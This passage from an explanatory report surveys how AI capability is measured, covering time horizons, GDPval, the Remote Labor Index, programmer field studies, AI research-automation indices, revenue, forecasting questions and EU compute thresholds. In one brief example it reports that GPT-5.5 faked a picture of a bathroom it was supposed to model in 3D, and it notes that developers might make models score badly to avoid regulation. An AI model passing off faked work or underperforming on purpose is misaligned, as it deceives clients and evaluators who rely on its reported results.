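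Some of Naam's gap probably comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. People inside a laboratory know their own code, so the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Messy tasks, faulty tools and errors in the estimates would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 2 to 8. This comparison is rough, because METR measured the difference on its own software. Naam's longer horizons are also extrapolations rather than METR measurements, and his figure for OpenAI includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He is still right that the horizon on METR's chart should not be read as the length of an ordinary working task that someone can hand to an AI.

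METR likewise says of its own chart that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with people and have no automatic measure of success. In a later study, it found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. For example, code that passes every test can still be too badly written for a project to accept.

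The November update adds tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models extensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check. Time may also be a poorer measure of difficulty for this kind of work. Someone with worse judgment could spend a month on an evaluation without realizing it is useless, when an experienced researcher might see why within an hour.

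## Measures taken from real work and deployment

Researchers can also find out whether AI can do messy work by testing it on jobs that people have paid for, or by studying what happens when companies use it. OpenAI also uses paid work as the standard in its definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work".

"Most" could refer to jobs or to wages. Suppose an economy has 60 jobs that pay $20,000 a year and 40 that pay $100,000. A system that could do only the lower-paid jobs could do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 23% of the wages.

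The value of work also changes as AI gets better at it. The freelancing marketplace Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. If evaluators weighted work by its current price, a skill would count for less once AI made it cheaper. They can avoid this by using prices from a fixed year.

### Two tests built from paid work

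In OpenAI's *GDPval* paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used official statistics to choose which occupations to include. From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation qualified as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o classified the tasks. The 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

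Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files, and a finished product made by a person. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with the human expert's, without being told which is which. In the first round, they rated 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the human expert's or better. The graders may sometimes have guessed the source, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. Pairs of human graders agreed 71% of the time.

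This scale counts ties as wins for the model, so parity with experts is above the 50% that readers often assume. If two equally good experts tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%, so a model would need 57% to match them.

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. They excluded physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and anything that judges couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. That left 240 projects, including 3D models, animated advertisements and floor plans. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

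Judges see the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The best agent in the first round passed on six projects, or 2.5%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Because almost every project failed, chance alone would produce high agreement. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

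| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Public tasks | 220 of 1,320 | 10 of 240 |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | No score found | 15.8% |

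The GDPval score for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, put Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol's work should win about 56% of comparisons with Astra's. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work. Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

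The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newer Remote Labor Index scores. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. Fable 5's lead is large enough to be convincing, but the gap between the other two could easily be due to chance. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, calculated when judges had assessed only 218 projects.

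Better harnesses account for some of the rise from 2.5%. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more. Nobody has published a score for an old model with the new harness, so the models' share of the improvement is unknown.

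### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat human professionals in 85% of comparisons on one test and 6% on another. Both tests count ties as successes, so the scoring rules alone can't explain such a large gap.

Length doesn't explain much of it either. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks, and a model with an 85% chance of success on each task would still complete four in a row 52% of the time. The Center for AI Safety also found that models succeeded no less often on projects that took people longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours.

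That finding conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizons. It also differs from Anthropic's finding, based on records of Claude use, that success fell as tasks got longer. Both patterns are possible if longer tasks are harder within a given kind of work, but the kind of work matters more than length when a test mixes many kinds.

The kind of work is probably the main reason the scores differ. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that produce text or office files, whereas most of the freelance projects need multimedia, where models are weaker. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs, which took a freelancer 60 hours of fiddly work. The software may also hold models back, since Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktops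 the agents used and they had to use less capable programs.

The projects also came from real clients, whereas experts wrote the GDPval tasks for a test and supplied everything needed to complete them. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context.

Scores on a third test, APEX-Agents, fall in between. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take about two hours, and require finding the relevant files among irrelevant ones. The top score was 30% in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 later reached 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. These scores are lower than GDPval's even though the tasks are much shorter, but the comparison is rough because APEX-Agents uses a different scoring method and deliberately difficult tasks.

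GDPval covers only a few tasks from each occupation, and the Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so neither 85% nor 16% is the share of the economy that AI can automate. All three tests give the AI one set of instructions and judge the result. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking.

Human judges are expensive, which limits how often anyone can run these tests. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which it had calibrated on older models. The AI judge ranked the models nearly correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score human judges gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges struggle with the same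 software as the AI workers they assess.

### What happens when programmers use AI

Field studies of programmers show whether AI helps in ordinary work, which includes interruptions and old code. The best-known is METR's randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

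The tools in that trial are now very old. METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The follow-up also had a selection problem, because it gets harder to find people who will work without AI as AI becomes more useful. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the true speed-up was larger than the estimate. METR thought it was, and decided to change the design.

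*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers at one company before and after the company introduced a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, and their total number rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The company kept up partly by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The proportion with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the number with none rose about ninefold. AI-written changes were as likely to be accepted as others, after adjusting for author, month and size. But the company had begun to approve some changes automatically, so this is weak evidence that quality was unchanged. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance. The study has no comparison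 company, so other events in the same period could have contributed to the rise.

Coding activity can grow much faster than software output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

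Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how such a large gain can shrink. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

A 180% increase makes *s* equal to 2.8. If coding were 36% of the work behind a release, the formula would give 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or 1.30, which matches the 30% rise in releases. The 36% is only an illustration, and some of the extra activity may have been worthless. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same problem at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck.

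The measured effect of AI on programming can therefore be 180%, 30% or almost nothing, depending on whether researchers count activity, releases or downloads. Activity most closely reflects what the models can do. Releases depend more on reviewers, managers and customers, and downloads depend on them more still.

### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have a particular reason to measure their own work, because AI that speeds up AI research could speed up its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show whether this is happening. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Scores rose from about 20% to saturation in 15 months, but reproducing results is only a prerequisite for doing research.

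Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, a rating of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The AI judge failed on freelance projects, which is a reason for caution here. If Claude exaggerated its own role by the same factor of 2.3 to 2.9, the true share would be 9% to 11%. Nobody has shown that it did, and rating who led a project is a different task from inspecting a 3D model. Anthropic could check by having people rate a random sample of the same work.

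AI's share of work can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose a laboratory's staff lead 100 projects, and cheap AI labour then makes it worthwhile to run 35 minor ones that would otherwise not have been done. AI would lead 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, while the staff still led the original 100. To interpret the index, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic weights a routine experiment against a choice of research direction, and whether the company had changed what it allows Claude to do unsupervised.

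OpenAI reports success rates on its researchers' tasks, and these rates are easier to interpret. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention, so the success rate partly measures what people and the system do together.

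In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores kept rising. He may be right that benchmarks overstate progress in research. But researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as models improve, which can keep the success rate flat. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks with each new model would distinguish between the two explanations.

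In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

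With this design, the models couldn't have seen the answers in training, and the graders knew the question better than an ordinary reviewer would. But the graders also knew they were judging a machine's attempt at their own work, and may have favoured their own approach.

The study also included only two papers, and a system that succeeded on 26% of such questions would fail both 55% of the time. The study therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's index, which also covers engineering as well as open-ended questions. The study agrees with METR's finding that models are much weaker where a computer can't check the answer.

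### What revenue and adoption measure

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark because customers have to pay. Companies usually quote a run rate, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI's exceeded $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. That would be a rise of about 75% in under seven weeks, which is so large that the two reports may have counted different things. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July.

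Adoption by businesses has grown much more slowly. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write one advertisement counts as much in the Census figure as a bank that runs thousands of agents. If revenue doubles while the number of firms using AI rises by 22%, spending per firm rises by 64%. The actual calculation is more complicated because much of the laboratories' revenue comes from consumers and other countries, but most of the recent growth probably reflects heavier use rather than new users.

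Revenue depends on price as well as capability. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on its main index, but cost $3.26 and $7.63 per task respectively. Anthropic would therefore collect more than twice as much revenue as OpenAI for the same number of tasks. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per unit of text for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra uses less text, so a task costs about 60% more. If customers switched to Astra for the same work, OpenAI's revenue from that work would rise by about 60%, although Astra scores only 6 points higher on the index. A price war could shrink revenue even as models improved.

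A company can also win customers through a larger sales team, a free trial or inclusion in software that offices already use, none of which changes what its model can do.

Organisations also take time to adapt. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption a lagging indicator because earlier inventions such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy. In Upwork's press release, the economist Nick Bloom says that most of the nearly 6,000 executives he and his colleagues surveyed reported little measurable impact from AI so far. Some of their firms may have bought tools that don't work well enough, and others may not have reorganised their work to use effective tools. These causes can't be distinguished by surveying results, but a test such as GDPval can help because it measures what a model can do without obstacles inside the company.

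Firms take time to learn to use the AI models they have bought, so revenue and adoption could keep rising for years after models stopped improving. A breakthrough that a laboratory kept for its own research would not increase either one.

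## The measures that forecasts and laws rely on

Forecasters of AI need an event that others can recognise when it happens, and lawmakers need a threshold that developers can check their models against. Both depend on a measure of AI, and choosing a different measure can move a forecast by decades or change which models a law covers.

### What has to happen, and when

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, runs two well-known questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), written by a user named Anthony, requires a single system to pass four tests. An earlier wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, calls them easy for a typical college-educated person:

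- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the SAT maths exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

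The "first general AI" question is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small play-money market that copies the question's rules, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car and do well on older tests of knowledge and programming. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition both too strict and too loose, because a system that could do any remote job might fail for lack of robot hands, and a system that passed might still be unable to carry out a long project.

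The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a very high standard, but only for non-physical work. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, which requires beating the best human performance but only on "the vast majority" of tasks.

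The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the milestones it forecasts by what a company would choose to do. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a date for the first milestone, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the second.

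| Forecast | Made in | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | April to May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Automated coder (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project) | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | 2027 |

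The names of these milestones don't reliably show the order in which forecasters expect them to be reached. Some forecasters expect a system that passes four tests chosen in 2020 at about the same time as others expect one that can replace every researcher in an AI company. The November forecast also implies an earlier date for an automated coder than the April forecast does, because a company that no longer needed human researchers would hardly need human programmers.

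The experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that it arrives this century, and they give that assumption an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance overall by 2050 (50% of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. They put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall median is somewhere around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions needn't come from the same people.

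Forecasters also disagree when they use the same definition of AGI. In 2022, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's definition, according to 80,000 Hours. Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner, perhaps because the site attracts people unusually interested in AI. The superforecasters also answered before ChatGPT came out.

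### Why one date moved later

AI capabilities rose quickly from late 2025 to mid-2026, yet Metaculus users pushed back their date for weakly general AI:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Some delay is natural when an event hasn't happened yet. If forecasters always thought it was two years away, the forecast date would move one month later every month. That could explain most of the ten-month delay in the first nine months. But the date for the harder question moved eight months earlier over the same period, so something about the weakly general question probably made its date later.

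The forecasting question's old tests are the obvious place to look for problems. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by the academic Ethan Mollick that AI had met three of the four conditions and only the Atari game remained. Even if he is right, he credits the three passes to different systems (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), and the question requires one system to pass everything. The limit of ten SAT exams is also hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet, because outsiders can't see what was in its training data.

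The Turing test may be harder than Mollick suggests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can identify a chatbot by asking for something its developer has told it to refuse, and a more capable model won't necessarily be better at avoiding detection this way.

In late 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had an estimate of April 2026 for AI learning the Atari game in under 30 minutes, a far stricter limit than the 100 hours allowed in the weakly general AI question. If the 62 forecasters were right, the game shouldn't delay weakly general AI until late 2027. The later date may instead reflect that companies have little reason to put one model through all four tests and publish the results.

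The tests are therefore a good explanation for the delay up to July 2026, but not for the reversal afterwards. By October, both dates on Metaculus were much earlier, although neither set of tests had changed.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. To predict when an automated coder will arrive, the group first estimates how much effective compute such a coder would need. In its August 2026 update, it based this estimate on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue.

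Forecasters who use time horizons have to decide what length of task an automated coder could complete. The April update cut one such requirement from three years of human work to one. A simplified calculation shows the method. Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes with 80% success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 9.3 doublings longer. At 4.2 months per doubling, reaching that length would take 39 months, until mid-2029. Requiring three years of work would add only 7 months.

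The result depends much more on whether the doublings speed up. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would fall to 26 months, and if each took 10% more, it would rise to 60 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The data can't determine this setting well, and the AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

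Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The group's simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which an automated coder arrives, and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is:

wait = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Reaching the target then takes 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the full model's median, adds less than 4 months. This is why the group prefers uplift to time horizons, for which the target is far less certain.

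But the starting point is less certain. With the same target and doubling time, an uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, gives a wait of 44 months, while an uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives 13 months. Staff may misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The evidence for the doubling time is also rough, because it compares the average in that survey with an earlier median of 1.25 from especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool.

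The group found that the leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To forecast when a company will first build an automated coder, it extends that relationship to the revenue it guesses the company would have at that point. If the index rises 15 points a year, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the forecast date by a year. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing a company devotes to customers.

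All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had guessed the inputs without first calculating the results. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. The methods also use the same model of how fast effective compute will grow, so a mistake in that model would affect all of them.

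### How one report changed the forecasts

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

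They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on software research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
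| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates differ by more than a year, although the same group produced them all in the same week. The February date also moves later if the simulations must match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in many of the simulations.

The evidence for the faster pace comes largely from a composite index. Naam reports that METR found Anthropic's internal capability index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. Such an index is much better at ranking models than at showing whether progress has sped up. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer.

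The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, on which the forecast relies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, who wasn't surprised by the report, still gives a superhuman AI researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

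### Training compute in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, as a first indication of this instead of testing it directly. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties.

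For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens would take 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²³, operations. The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher.

Both thresholds allow exceptions. A speech-transcription model may use more than 10²³ operations without being general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A developer can argue that a model above 10²⁵ poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that level as posing one.

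Compute has advantages for a regulator. Developers can estimate it before training begins, it has a true zero and no ceiling, and leaked test questions don't affect it. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model, so ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order. This might not matter for a threshold that both models exceed, but it makes compute a poor way to track progress.

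A fixed compute threshold also becomes a poorer guide to capability as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, and the presumption would no longer apply to it. Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a different harness, though its training was the same.

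Adjusting for better algorithms, as the AI Futures Project does, still requires measuring capability. To say that a new method is worth three times as much compute, researchers must first establish that two models are equally capable. The project makes this point too, and doubts that a single figure for training compute still captures what determines capability.

Compute is an even weaker guide to generality, since a developer could spend 10²⁵ operations on a program that only plays chess. The Commission's condition about generating language or images helps, because a system that can answer in words can at least attempt many kinds of task. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, has proposed measuring capability and generality directly. That would fit the Act's wording better, but regulators would have to choose the tasks, set pass marks and replace saturated tests.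 Developers would also have a reason to make their models score badly, since high scores would bring extra duties. Regulators could still use compute to decide which models to test first.

### How past forecasts have turned out

Experts have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, they forecast a score of 14%, and models reached 33%. In the survey that began on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

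The same experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about 6 months at the recent pace, so they must have either expected a sharp slowdown or not extended the trend.

Forecasts of broader milestones have sometimes been too early. The Decoder reported that Metaculus users had moved their forecast for weakly general AI from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open. A median forecast should be too early half the time, so one miss doesn't discredit it, but a 16-year change in a single year suggests that the forecasts were never very stable.

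*AI 2027* has the most detailed record because it included dated, numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the forecast's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure sorts the predictions into categories. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 the group's estimate of the pace was 70% to 90%.

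Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. All three assessments could be right, since AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones.

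A useful measure should also help predict other measures. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months. The rule also roughly fits the 50% horizons. GPT-4 and o1 are 16.5 points apart, so the rule predicts 3.3 doublings, which matches the measured tenfold increase. From o1 to GPT-5, the rule predicts a rise from 40 minutes to about 110, but METR measured 137 minutes on its original tasks and about 180 on the expanded set.

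This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because both measures rise steadily over time. Predicting which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon would be a stricter test. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, has used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours. METR could not have checked horizons that long with the tasks it used for Mythos.
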